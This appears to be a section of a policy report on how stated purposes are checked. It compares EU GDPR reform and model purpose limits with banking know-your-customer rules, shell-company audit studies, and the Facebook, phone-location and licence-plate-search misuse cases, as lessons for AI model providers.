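In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus package. One amendment would have narrowed the definition of personal data. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the member states kept the existing definition when they agreed their Council position in October 2026, and added rules on pseudonymisation instead. An April draft, described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), required the European Data Protection Board to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation effectively stops a recipient from identifying people.

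Another amendment concerns research. Article 5(1)(b) currently says that reuse for research shall "not be considered to be incompatible" with the original purpose. According to William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission's version would treat such reuse as compatible regardless of the conditions in Article 6(4). EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the Commission has also widened the definition of research, so that companies could pass off large-scale AI development as science. The Council's April draft partly answered this objection by defining research by qualities such as independence, verifiable results and a contribution to the public interest, though it still spared research a separate compatibility test. A letting agency building a product for sale would struggle to meet that definition.

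The Commission also wanted an article confirming that companies may rely on their "legitimate interest" to develop AI with personal data. The April draft dropped the article on the ground that regulators already accepted this. A September draft restored it, as Tar reported in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (2026), and it is in the October text. The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), says that companies could then use almost any personal data they can obtain. That may go too far, because a legal ground for using data and a compatible purpose are separate requirements. The article would make the Cologne agency's lawyers more confident, but it would not by itself settle whether the agency may train on old applications.

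None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February and can then start negotiating with the Council.

### Attaching purposes to models

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that a model should stay limited to the purpose its training data were collected for, even when the data are anonymous. They imagine a hospital that trains a model to detect psychiatric illness from voice recordings that patients volunteered for medical research. The hospital then sells the model to an insurer, which runs it on calls from people applying for cover. The GDPR does not prevent the sale if the model is anonymous. It does apply to the insurer's use of the calls, but applicants may have to consent if they want insurance.

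One proposal would let people train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data were collected. Under a second rule, which covers data sets, anyone who trains a model would have to prove why the data were originally collected, and the model would be limited to that purpose. The developer would therefore have to trace the data's origin even if the data were anonymous.

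The developer would define the model's purpose when training it, and the same limit would bind anyone who later obtained a copy. Developers of models suited to high-risk reuse would have to register with a supervisory authority. This could be an existing authority under the EU's AI Act or Digital Services Act, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier suggest building on the AI Act's database of high-risk systems. Both the developer and the company reusing the model would be responsible for abuse. Through registration, the authority could learn of a risky model before anyone misused it, which the GDPR's system of self-assessment doesn't ensure. The rule would also protect future tenants, whom the compatibility test leaves out.

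Detecting violations would still be difficult. In the heise online interview *AI models*, Ruschemeier argues that models are easier to regulate than data sets because they need infrastructure and can't appear just anywhere. This is true of the largest models, but a tenant-scoring model might run on an office laptop.

The proposal is also poorly suited to general-purpose models. Developers train these models on text that millions of people wrote for many different reasons, and customers use them for everything from poetry to tenant screening. Almost all uses would be unlawful if the writers' original purposes bind the model, and almost none would be if the developer may declare "general assistance" as the purpose.

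Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that a model becomes more dangerous as public control over its possible uses weakens. They therefore see the lack of a purpose as a reason to regulate general-purpose models more closely, and they criticise the AI Act's exemptions for generative AI. They also reject an older complaint that purpose limits stifle open-ended research with large data sets, because they think limits on models would help such research by protecting against abuse of its results. These are decent reasons for wanting a limit, but they leave open what purpose the developer of a general-purpose model should declare.

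Ruschemeier's interview points to a more practical version, in which the law prohibits some purposes and supports others. Ruschemeier cites the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for sharing health data, which allows broad categories of research and education but forbids reuse for advertising or for credit and insurance contracts. A similar list for general-purpose models would closely resemble the usage policies that Anthropic and OpenAI already publish. However, a public authority would write the list and could fine people who had never accepted a company's terms.

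## Know-your-customer checks in banking

Governments impose know-your-customer (KYC) rules that require banks to check who their customers are and monitor what they do, to keep criminal money out of the financial system. Customers do not have to pick a lawful purpose from a list to open an account.

The international standards come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989. About 180 countries have accepted them, though they are not law by themselves. In the United States, many of the detailed rules come from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury.

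### From the first form to the suspicion report

Suppose the Ohio property manager from the tenant-screening case opens a business account. The bank must first obtain the company's name, address and taxpayer number. The federal rule, eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, then requires the bank to verify enough to form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the customer. It might ask for the articles of incorporation, or compare the company's answers with a public database or a consumer reporting agency's records. It must also check the name against government lists of suspected terrorists. The bank may open the account before it finishes verifying, but it needs procedures for closing the account if verification fails.

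The bank must also identify the company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, because incorporation papers show that the company exists but not who these people are. In the US, this means anyone who holds at least 25% of the company, plus one person who runs it. The bank verifies these people's identities, but it may generally rely on the company's certification that they are the beneficial owners unless it knows of a reason for doubt. A stand-in with a genuine passport could therefore pass the check.

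The bank next asks what the account is for. The property manager might say it expects rent from 300 tenants at the start of each month and will pay plumbers, insurers and a mortgage lender. The bank uses the answer to build a risk profile.

The bank must then keep monitoring the account. The eCFR requires "ongoing monitoring to identify and report suspicious transactions", and updates to customer information where the risk calls for them. In practice, software flags unusual payments and an employee reviews them. If large transfers from overseas trading companies start to arrive in the property manager's account and leave again the next day, the bank may ask why. If it still suspects a crime, it must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, even without proof, and it may not tell the customer.

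KYC therefore tests identity and conduct, and it tests purpose mainly by comparing the customer's description of its business with its payments. The same kind of comparison should have exposed the ChoicePoint subscriber that ordered far more reports than it had apartments. It works badly when a customer's crimes look like its ordinary business. For example, if a property manager laundered money through inflated repair bills, its payments would fit its stated business fairly well.

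Banks have one great advantage over model providers, because they can see money enter and leave an account for as long as the customer uses it. A model provider can't see what happens to an answer after delivering it.

### Ownership rules as of 2026

The US Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in 2021, to give the authorities better evidence of who owns a company than the customer's word. The Act required companies to report their beneficial owners to a FinCEN database from January 2024. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), federal courts in Texas temporarily blocked the reporting rules, and in March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing them against American companies and citizens. A final rule in August 2026 made the exemption for American companies permanent. Only companies formed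 abroad and registered to do business in the US may still have to report, and only about owners who are not US persons. FinCEN also announced that it would delete the information US persons had already reported.

Banks used to have to ask a company about its owners every time it opened an account. Since February 2026, they have had to ask only when it opens its first account, unless they later learn something that casts doubt on the earlier answers or their own risk procedures call for another check.

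In November, FinCEN proposed writing this relief into the regulations. The proposal would also specify what banks must collect about each owner and confirm that they may ask for more, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence, Codify Beneficial Ownership Relief* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) notes that some of the changes concern immigration status. The comment period closes on 19 January 2027, according to EconoTimes's *US Treasury proposes expanded customer checks for financial firms* (2026).

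The European Union has kept its ownership registers. Each member state runs one, and banks must report any discrepancy they find between the register and a customer's answers. The Court of Justice struck down general public access to the registers in 2022 on privacy grounds, and a 2024 directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists. For now, banks follow national laws based on EU directives. A single regulation is due to replace much of that law in July 2027, and a new EU authority in Frankfurt is due to supervise some of the riskiest institutions directly from 2028.

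An American bank therefore relies more on what its customer certifies than a European one, which can check the certification against a register. The company also supplies the information in the register, but lying consistently in two places is harder, and the register may show that the company reported something different last year.

### Relying on another firm's checks

Suppose the property manager already has an account with a stockbroker and now wants one at a bank. The broker has already seen the papers, so asking for them again seems wasteful. US rules let the bank rely on the broker for some or all of the identification procedures, under the conditions in paragraph (a)(6) of the identification rule in the eCFR.

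The customer must have an account or a similar formal relationship with the broker, or be opening one. The bank's reliance on the broker must be "reasonable under the circumstances". The broker must have a legal duty to run an anti-money-laundering programme, and a federal financial regulator must supervise the broker. The broker must also sign a contract requiring it to certify to the bank every year that it has implemented its programme and that it, or its agent, will carry out the specified parts of the bank's identification procedures.

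The yearly certification covers the broker's programme, not the property manager. In a chain of attestation for AI outputs, the equivalent would be a software firm certifying to a router each year that it has a working system for checking landlords. But the software firm couldn't meet the banking standard, because no financial regulator supervises it. The broker's certification is useful to the bank only because an examiner might inspect the broker.

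American and international rules seem to differ on who is responsible when a bank relies on another firm's faulty customer check. When US regulators issued the identification rule in 2003, they explained that a bank would not be responsible for the other firm's failures if its reliance was reasonable and it had the required contract and certifications. The FATF standard, reproduced in *Recommendation 17* by the Caribbean regional body CFATF, leaves "the ultimate responsibility" with the institution that relies on the third party. That institution must obtain the necessary information immediately and take steps to ensure it can get copies of the underlying documents.

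The American version gives a bank a reason to collect the right paperwork and do no more. The requirement that reliance be "reasonable" limits this, since a bank that knew its broker was careless could hardly claim the protection. The FATF version gives the bank a reason to test the broker's work, but it also makes reliance less attractive, because the bank saves effort but keeps all the risk. In a chain where intermediaries profit from the customers they check, the FATF version looks safer.

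Recommendation 17 also limits what a bank can hand over. A third party can identify the customer, find the owners and understand the purpose of the relationship, but the bank has to do the monitoring itself. Guidance in the regulatory library Better Regulation adds that the third party will usually have its own relationship with the customer. A contractor that merely processes forms for the bank differs because it has no knowledge of its own to contribute.

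### Customers the bank never meets

In correspondent banking, one bank (the correspondent) makes payments for the customers of another bank (the respondent). For example, a bank in Tallinn with no American branch can hold an account at a bank in New York and send its customers' dollar payments through that account. This is probably the closest thing in finance to a model provider that sells through a router.

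Recommendation 13 of the FATF standards (2012, updated several times since) covers correspondent banking, in which one bank, the correspondent, provides services to another, the respondent. Before it opens the account, the correspondent has to understand the respondent's business and reputation, assess its controls against money laundering, and get approval from senior management. The correspondent's customer is the respondent bank, and the FATF does not expect the correspondent to run identity checks on that bank's own customers.

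Banks do much of this through questionnaires and certifications. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, has agreed on a standard questionnaire with more than a hundred questions about the respondent's ownership, customers, monitoring and training. American law adds a certification, which foreign banks renew every three years. In it, the foreign bank states that it is not a shell bank (one with no physical presence anywhere), names its owners, and appoints someone in the US to receive legal papers.

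US credit reporting law is stricter in one respect, since a reseller must name every end user to the original agency before getting the report. But correspondent banks still get some information, because FATF rules require wire transfers to carry the names of the sender and the recipient. A correspondent can compare those names with sanctions lists and notice when the same obscure company keeps appearing, although it learns little from the name of a shell company.

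Danske Bank, Denmark's largest, shows how such a chain can fail. Its Estonian branch served thousands of customers who lived outside Estonia, many of them in Russia and other former Soviet states. An investigation commissioned by the bank found that about €200 billion had passed through these customers' accounts between 2007 and 2015. The branch relied on American correspondent banks for dollars, and they asked about its customers and controls.

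According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Danske knew by February 2014 from internal audits, regulators and a whistleblower that the branch's controls were inadequate and that some of its customers were making highly suspicious transactions. It nevertheless gave the American banks false answers about the branch's compliance programme, its monitoring and the risks its customers posed. The department said that $160 billion in payments for these customers went through American banks. In December 2022 Danske pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit bank fraud and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion.

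The questionnaires didn't stop the money, but they made the cover-up a crime against the American banks, which let American prosecutors bring a case over the conduct of an Estonian branch. One correspondent bank had also stopped serving the branch in 2013, years before the scandal became public. So questioning and monitoring customers can work, but the branch still had other correspondents to use.

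The whistleblower, Howard Wilkinson, who ran the bank's trading operation in the Baltic countries, had noticed that a British partnership with an account at the branch was telling the UK company register it was dormant while the branch was handling its payments. Anyone at the branch could have made the same comparison, and KYC consists mostly of comparing a customer's statements with its conduct.

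### Seven thousand requests for an anonymous company

Danske is one case, and cases come to light for all sorts of reasons. In *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tried to find out how gatekeepers behave when nobody is investigating them. They studied corporate service providers, which set up companies for other people and, under FATF standards, should establish who will really own each company.

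The researchers invented 21 consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially. Under these aliases they sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 providers in 181 countries, according to their later book. They varied the emails at random. In the baseline emails, the sender was a citizen of a rich country with little corruption. In others, the sender worked in government procurement in a corrupt country, or came from a country associated with terrorism and claimed to work for Islamic charities in Saudi Arabia. Other emails mentioned the international rules, warned of penalties, or offered extra money for confidentiality.

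In 48% of their replies, the providers did not ask for certified identity documents, and in 22% they did not ask for any identity document. One provider told a customer with a terrorist-financing profile that anonymous incorporation would cost an extra $25, and that for a plain incorporation "we don't require any documents from you at all".

Findley and colleagues report that the apparently corrupt customers got fewer replies than the baseline customer, and that providers who did reply to them were less likely to ask for certified documents. The second result looks fragile. In the raw counts for the international sample, which Zimmerman gives in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, the share of all emails that led to a demand for certified documents fell from 18.9% to 15.2%, but mainly because fewer providers replied. Among those who replied, the share was about 34% for the baseline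 customer and 33% for the corrupt one. It is safer to say that an obvious corruption risk made providers warier of replying but no more careful once they did. The terrorism profile had a somewhat better effect, since the share of emails that led to an offer without any documents fell from 8.7% to 5.4%.

Mentioning the international rules had no significant effect across the whole sample. Offering a premium made providers less likely to ask for certified documents. In a separate American sample, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, reduced the share of emails that produced an undocumented offer from 11.1% to 7.6%, but more providers ignored the email. Only nine of the 1,722 American providers asked for proper identification.

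Providers in tax havens were much better at checking customers' identities than those in rich countries. Zimmerman reports that an untraceable company was three times as hard to get in a tax haven. This is probably because many tax havens licensed and audited these firms, often after years of foreign pressure, while the US did not. Findley and colleagues found that providers in several countries that regulate them had nearly perfect records. This is a correlation, and tax havens differ from the US in other ways, but it fits the finding that most providers didn't change their behaviour when a stranger quoted the rules to them.

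A country's official grade barely predicted how its providers behaved. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, compared the results of 2,161 requests to 1,639 providers with the FATF's country assessments. The grades on company ownership explained less than 4% of the variation in what providers did, and the grades on two other relevant standards explained almost none. They also found that providers in tax havens responded when the email mentioned international law, an effect hidden in the worldwide average.

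The experiment measured offers made by email rather than companies actually delivered. Some of the more careless providers might have asked for a passport later. The results also don't cover banks, which regulators supervise much more closely.

### The same test on banks

For their next experiment, reported in *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed real shell companies around the world and asked internationally connected banks to open accounts for them. Some companies came from the British Virgin Islands or the Seychelles, and others from Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh, which rank badly for corruption. One entity was a trust in Pakistan, meant to suggest a risk of terrorist financing. Companies from Australia and New Zealand served as the baseline. Half of the emails to banks included an extra sentence or two, such as a mention of penalties or a statement that the owner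 would not disclose his identity.

A draft of the study, *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), reports that about 5,000 banks received 15,563 emails and sent 3,532 replies, a response rate of 22.7%. Banks that didn't reply weren't necessarily being cautious, since roughly three-quarters of the banks had also ignored a harmless inquiry beforehand. The researchers then telephoned 95 of the silent banks but couldn't reach most of them.

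Banks were less sensitive to risk than 116 scholars of international political economy had predicted before the experiment. Banks refused the secretive owner and the Pakistani entities more often, but those that remained willing didn't ask riskier customers for more proof. It also made no difference whether a company reported $500,000 or $30 million in business, which makes simple greed a poor explanation. The draft's explanation is that large organisations follow scripts, so an employee with a checklist for new corporate accounts works through it whoever is asking.

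According to the ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), about a third of the replies that asked for more documents did not specify that the documents had to identify the real owner. A representative's passport might have met those requests.

In the draft, Findley and colleagues call this a failure of the risk-based approach. In the abstract of the published article, they say instead that banks are "moderately responsive to risk", though the effects are small. The milder wording seems right, because these were first replies to unsolicited emails and a bank might check more closely before opening an account. Still, the most important finding for anyone designing a similar system is that banks tend to simply accept or refuse customers, when the rules call for them to decide how closely to check each one.

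Incentives also matter later, when banks decide what to report. Gao, Pacelli and Schneemeier (2022) studied suspicious activity reports in the US, using the growth of shale gas in unrelated states to separate changes in a bank's incentives from changes in local crime. Banks more exposed to this growth filed fewer reports. The results suggest that criminals and lax banks tend to match with each other, which would also be a risk in any scheme that let AI customers choose who vouches for them.

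### How much criminal money it stops

Know-your-customer checks probably do very little to stop money laundering, if measured by the money that authorities seize. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of what criminals launder through the financial system, and perhaps only 0.2%. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimated that anti-money-laundering policy has an effect of less than 0.1% on criminal finances and that compliance costs more than a hundred times the sums recovered.

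These percentages depend on a guess at the world's total criminal profits, because no full record of them exists. Levi, Reuter and Halliday argued in 2018 that the available data are too poor to evaluate the system properly. But the guess would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more for the results to look good.

A better objection is that seizures are the wrong measure. Bank records help convict people even when their money is gone, and some criminals may keep their money in cash, or commit fewer crimes, because banks are hard for them to use. Nobody has measured this deterrence well either. The experiments make it unlikely that anonymous companies were ever scarce enough to deter a determined launderer, but they are weaker evidence about an ordinary thief who doesn't know how to buy one.

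### Lawful customers whom banks drop

A bank that can't tell which of its risky customers are criminals can drop all of them, a practice bankers call de-risking. This often makes commercial sense, because constantly monitoring a small account may cost more than the account earns, and a regulator is more likely to punish a bank for keeping a criminal than for dropping an honest customer. The FATF has criticised de-risking, arguing that banks should judge customers one by one.

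Firms that handle other people's money are particularly at risk of losing their bank accounts. In 2013 Barclays told some 250 British money-transfer businesses that it would close their accounts. One was Dahabshiil, the largest carrier of remittances to Somalia, where many families depended on relatives abroad. Barclays worried about whether such businesses checked their own customers properly, which it couldn't easily verify. Dahabshiil won a temporary injunction, and the two sides settled in 2014. Whole countries can lose banking relationships too. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, and by more in countries with weak controls on illicit money.

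The Mercatus Center's *Why Government Shouldn't Regulate Reputation Risk at Banks* lists payday lenders, gun shops, churches and coal mines among those in America who have complained that regulators pressed banks to close their accounts. Hill's *Regulating Bank Reputation Risk* describes how a federal regulator told banks to drop payday lenders as part of a campaign called Operation Choke Point. The stated reason was "reputation risk", the danger that the public would think less of the bank. Banks were already gatekeepers because they checked customers' identities, and officials found it convenient to use them for a purpose that had little to do with identity.

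In 2025 two of the main US bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve, stopped examining banks for reputation risk. That may help the gun shops, but it does less for a money-transfer firm, which still costs its bank more to monitor than it pays in fees.

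## Three systems that relied on recipients' stated purposes

Bank examiners can read a bank's customer files and punish the bank for careless checks. Facebook's app developers, firms that bought phone locations, and police officers who searched licence-plate camera records faced much less scrutiny. They stated a purpose or promised to follow some rules, and usually got the information at once. Online services handled their requests automatically, much as an AI company's service handles requests from its customers.

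### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

From 2010, Facebook let outside developers build apps, such as games and quizzes, that collected user data through an API. When someone installed an app, its developer could also get dozens of details about that person's friends, including their birthdays, religion and "likes". The friends did not have to agree, and they could opt out only on a settings page for apps, which people who didn't use apps had no reason to visit.

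In return, developers accepted Facebook's Platform Policy. According to a complaint by the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2019), the policy had banned developers since at least 2012 from selling user data or giving it to anyone who intended to profit from it. The U.S. Department of Justice, which sued Facebook on the same day, notes that developers could not pass even anonymous or derived data to a data broker. The policy therefore covered a personality score calculated from someone's likes as well as the likes themselves.

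Facebook did little to check that developers kept it. Developers ticked a box, and Facebook generally did not vet them or their apps, which numbered more than 36 million in 2012. An automated tool confirmed that each app had a working link to a privacy policy, but Facebook did not review the policy's contents.

Aleksandr Kogan, a University of Cambridge researcher, accepted the Platform Policy in November 2013 when he created an app for his studies. The following June he agreed to collect data for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. His company had about 270,000 people recruited and paid to install the app and take a personality test. Kogan used their answers and their friends' likes to predict the personalities of tens of millions of those friends. He matched the scores to voter records and sent them to Cambridge Analytica for targeting advertisements. In 2015 he also gave Cambridge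 Analytica the names, birthdates, locations and some of the likes of about 30 million Americans, and the consultancy paid his company £200,000.

Kogan had no restrictions to pass on, because the policy banned the transfer altogether. So, as far as the two complaints show, Cambridge Analytica received the data without promising Facebook anything about it.

Facebook learned of the transfer from the *Guardian*, which reported it on 11 December 2015. Within days, Kogan and Cambridge Analytica confirmed that he had passed on personality scores. Facebook told them to delete the data, and Cambridge Analytica replied that it had. In June 2016 Kogan signed a certification that he had deleted everything. The certification also showed that he had transferred the underlying Facebook data, contrary to what he and the firm had said in December. Cambridge Analytica signed a similar certification in April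 2017.

The certifications were of some use because they revealed a fact that both parties had concealed. But they were weak evidence of deletion, and Facebook had reasons to doubt them. According to the SEC, some Facebook advertising staff knew in late 2016 that Cambridge Analytica was naming its Facebook advertising audiences after personality traits. Staff had earlier called the firm "sketchy (to say the least)". Facebook hired forensic auditors only in March 2018, after journalists reported that copies of the data still existed.

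Facebook then estimated that up to 87 million users were affected, compared with about 50 million in earlier reports, as Segarra (2018) reported in *Facebook Says Millions More Users Were Affected by the Cambridge Analytica Scandal*. The company admitted that it did not know exactly what the app had shared or how many people it had affected, according to TechRadar's *Cambridge Analytica may actually have data on 87 million users, says Facebook*. The SEC's figure of 30 million is lower because it counts only Americans whose data Kogan is known to have transferred.

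Cambridge Analytica filed for bankruptcy in 2018. Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle the SEC's charge that it had described misuse to investors as hypothetical when it knew of a real case. It also agreed to pay $5 billion to settle with the FTC. The Congressional Research Service explains in *Facebook's $5 Billion Privacy Settlement with the Federal Trade Commission* that developers' access to user data had already been a key issue in a 2012 FTC order against Facebook.

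That earlier order made Facebook hire an independent assessor to review its privacy programme every two years. The Department of Justice alleged that Facebook never told the assessor that it punished developers partly according to how much business they brought in. The department also alleged that Facebook could not trace most of the data after developers collected it.

### Yearly certifications under the FTC's order

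Facebook agreed to new rules in July 2019, and a court approved them in April 2020. Under the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), each developer that receives user data for a consumer app or website must certify every year that it complies with Facebook's terms. It must also state its purpose for each type of data. A dating app, for example, would have to explain separately why it needs birthdays and why it needs photographs.

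Facebook must cut off a developer's access to any type of data for which the developer doesn't certify a purpose. It must cut off access to all data if the developer doesn't complete the yearly certification within a grace period of at most 30 days. It must monitor developers through manual reviews, automated scans and regular audits or tests. When it punishes developers, it may consider how serious the violation was but not how profitable the developer is. The assessor may no longer base a finding mainly on what Facebook's managers say.

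These duties would have fixed several faults in the old system, but they might not have stopped Kogan. He could have certified a research purpose every year. The recipients of his data would have certified nothing, because Facebook's terms generally forbid developers to share data with such "fourth parties". Only an audit of Kogan's dealings would have been likely to expose the sale.

There is little public evidence on how the certifications have worked. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta (formerly Facebook) of violating the order. In its *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause*, the FTC describes the certification duty but withholds nearly all its findings on developers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes in *Round Three FTC Proposes Further Restrictions on Meta's Privacy Practices* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2023) that the public version leaves unclear which gaps the assessor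 found.

The FTC did publish details of one failure. In 2018 Facebook promised to stop sending an app new private data about anyone who hadn't used the app for three months. Because of a coding error, the app could still get that data through a friend who was an active user. The error affected 17.4 million people before a Facebook engineer noticed it in June 2020. Throughout this period, a developer could have honestly certified its purpose for using people's birthdays while still receiving those of people who had stopped using its app.

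### Phone locations

A mobile carrier knows roughly where each customer's phone is, because the phone keeps connecting to the nearest mast. Until 2019, the largest American carriers sold access to these locations to aggregators, which resold it to firms offering services such as roadside assistance. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the carriers, describes how AT&T sold access to two aggregators, LocationSmart and Zumigo. Through them and other middlemen, AT&T's data reached 88 companies, including the aggregators.

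The firms at the end of the chain promised to tell phone owners what they were doing and get their consent. AT&T's contracts required the aggregators, which had their own contracts with the firms, to monitor whether the firms kept this promise. Each firm could use locations only for a specific "use case" that AT&T had approved in advance. According to DataGuidance, Verizon also asked the firms to describe themselves in an application, even though it had no contract with them. The carriers thus used both flow-down clauses and a form of upward disclosure.

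AT&T checked every day that each request had a matching consent record, but it did not ask its customers whether they had consented. It told the FCC that it had carried out five reviews or audits between 2016 and 2019, but withheld three as legally privileged. One of the other two found that both aggregators had repeatedly broken AT&T's security requirements, and the other found problems with the completeness of consents. AT&T said it had fixed these problems.

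None of this stopped Securus, which provides phone services to prisons, from using phone locations for a service that AT&T had never reviewed. AT&T had approved their use for a service handling inmates' collect calls, but Securus also used them to let police find a phone without its owner's knowledge. Officers were supposed to upload a warrant or similar authority, but Securus did not verify the documents. Cory Hutcheson, a Missouri sheriff, uploaded what a federal appeals court called "utterly irrelevant materials" and tracked people for reasons unrelated to police work.

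AT&T admitted that it could not tell these requests from legitimate ones, because their consent records were identical to those for the approved service. Its daily check could confirm that a record existed, but not whether anyone had consented.

The *New York Times* exposed the service in May 2018, and Hutcheson pleaded guilty to federal charges that November. When it announced the fines, the FCC said all four carriers it investigated had kept their programmes running after learning of the misuse, without reasonable safeguards to ensure that firms were actually getting consent. AT&T did not end its programme until March 2019.

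AT&T's contracts did not relieve it of responsibility, because the Communications Act holds a carrier responsible for the failures of anyone acting for it. OpenRouter's clause does roughly the opposite, making customers solely responsible for downstream violations. The FCC had also warned in 2007 that contractual safeguards would not remove the risk of sharing customer data, and that a carrier could not undo a leak by ending a contract.

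In April 2024 the FCC fined AT&T $57 million, Verizon nearly $47 million, T-Mobile $80 million and Sprint, which T-Mobile had bought in 2020, $12 million (Wireless Estimator, *Supreme Court rules 8-1*). The fines totaled about $196 million. Two of the five commissioners dissented. One of them, Brendan Carr, pointed out that location services had helped with medical emergencies and that the sheriff had already served jail time (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr*, 2024).

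The carriers appealed in different courts, with different results. In 2025 the Fifth Circuit cancelled AT&T's fine because the FCC had found the facts and imposed the punishment without a jury. The Second Circuit upheld Verizon's fine, and T-Mobile and Sprint lost their appeal in Washington that August, according to The Record's *Supreme Court rules FCC fines punishing telecom giants for sharing location data*.

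In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the FCC may issue such an order without a jury because the order does not oblige anyone to pay. To collect the money, the Department of Justice must sue within five years and prove the whole case again to a jury, and it may decide not to sue. The Court did not decide whether the carriers' safeguards were good enough. It upheld the judgment against Verizon and sent AT&T's case back to the Fifth Circuit.

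This makes the fines less threatening than they look. AT&T and Verizon had already paid, and Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) reports that companies had long treated these orders as demanding immediate payment. The government now concedes that companies can wait for further litigation before paying, without legal consequences. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) advises companies to judge the strength of an FCC case as the Department of Justice would. The next carrier fined for failing to check its resellers may well refuse to pay unless the government sues.

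### The reason field in licence-plate searches

Flock Safety supplies American police with roadside cameras that record the licence plate, make and model of every passing vehicle. Departments can share their cameras, so an officer in Texas may be able to search cameras in Illinois for a car. Before a search, Flock's software prompts the officer to enter a reason, a case number or both.

Flock presented this as a safeguard. Have I Been Flocked, a website that campaigns against the cameras, quotes the company as saying that every search requires a reason and stays in an audit trail indefinitely. A department that shares its cameras doesn't approve each outside search. It relies on the searching officer to give an honest reason and on that officer's department to supervise, though it can review a log of outside searches afterwards.

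Journalists and campaigners obtained many of these logs in 2025 and 2026. In August 2025 the Wisconsin Examiner found that officers at several agencies had entered only a full stop as their reason. One officer in Waukesha did so in nearly 400 searches, and the department retrained that officer only after the reporter asked about it. *Waukesha Sheriff Flock system data raises questions* (2025), by the campaign Ban the Cams, counts more than 6,700 searches by the county sheriff's department with the reason "investigation" and says that the department also used the cameras for evictions.

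A vague reason makes a proper search look the same as an improper one. It doesn't prove misuse, since most police searches presumably concern an investigation. False reasons are even harder to detect. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, argues that the public cannot practically check the log against the case file for every search, and nobody seems to have measured how many specific, plausible reasons are false.

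The logs still showed a good deal about how police used the cameras. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that more than 80 agencies had used terms such as "roma" or a slur for Romani people in hundreds of searches between June 2024 and October 2025, often without naming a suspected crime. In May 2026, after analysing millions of searches, the EFF reported that police were using the cameras for purposes beyond specific investigations, including running background checks and verifying where schoolchildren lived. Logs from Danville, Illinois, contained searches by police around the country who gave reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE", the federal immigration agency.

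In these cases, the officers apparently wrote down their reasons because they saw nothing wrong with them. Someone stalking a former partner would be less candid, but the other columns in the log can help identify misuse. Have I Been Flocked's *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse* discusses about 400 searches for one plate with the reason "sus", short for suspicious. The site accepts that these searches aren't hard evidence of a crime, but they are a good reason to ask the officers what they were doing.

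Flock has since replaced the free-text reason field with a list of approved reasons, according to Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*. That should stop officers from entering a full stop as the reason, but it may also eliminate the candid answers that exposed improper searches. In December 2025, Flock told police customers that the logs of outside agencies' searches would no longer include officers' names or the plates they searched for, 404 Media reported. Flock said this would protect officers and active investigations. A department can still see these details for its own officers, but if it shares its cameras, it can no longer tell from the log whether an outside officer has searched for the same car 400 times.

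Even the remaining records may not be stable. Van Pelt's *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same* found that 3–7% of entries changed from one day's download to the next. Police Magazine reports that Flock has launched compliance products that include help with audits. These might get more departments to read their own logs before a reporter asks about them.

### Who found the misuse

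The carriers had the strongest checks on paper. AT&T approved each purpose in advance, required its aggregators to monitor the firms below them, and could audit the programme or cut off access, and it used several of these powers. Facebook could also ban developers and had an outside assessor, but it did almost no checking before handing over data and enforced its rules unevenly afterwards. Police departments had detailed logs that they could have read at any time.

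The main discoveries nevertheless came from outsiders. Newspapers exposed Kogan's transfer and the Securus service, and journalists and campaigners found most of the known problems in the plate-reader logs. AT&T's auditors did find incomplete consents, and Facebook's advertising staff had asked for an investigation of Cambridge Analytica three months before the *Guardian* article, although they suspected it of a different offence. Checks that worked would rarely have become public, though, as in credit reporting.

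The cases also suggest why misuse can go undetected under a chain of promises. AT&T compared each Securus request with a consent record that came with the request, so a dishonest firm could pass the check by making the two match. Evidence was more useful when the recipient had not prepared it for the checker. Cambridge Analytica named its audiences to sell advertising, not to reassure Facebook, and the number of searches for a single license plate does not depend on the reason an officer gives.

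Outsiders also need access to the relevant records. Campaigners could get the plate-reader logs because police departments are subject to public-records laws, but nobody could have used those laws to demand AT&T's consent records. A property manager's false promise that a person reviews every rental application would probably be in a software firm's private files, so a rejected applicant could not compare it with what had happened to her.

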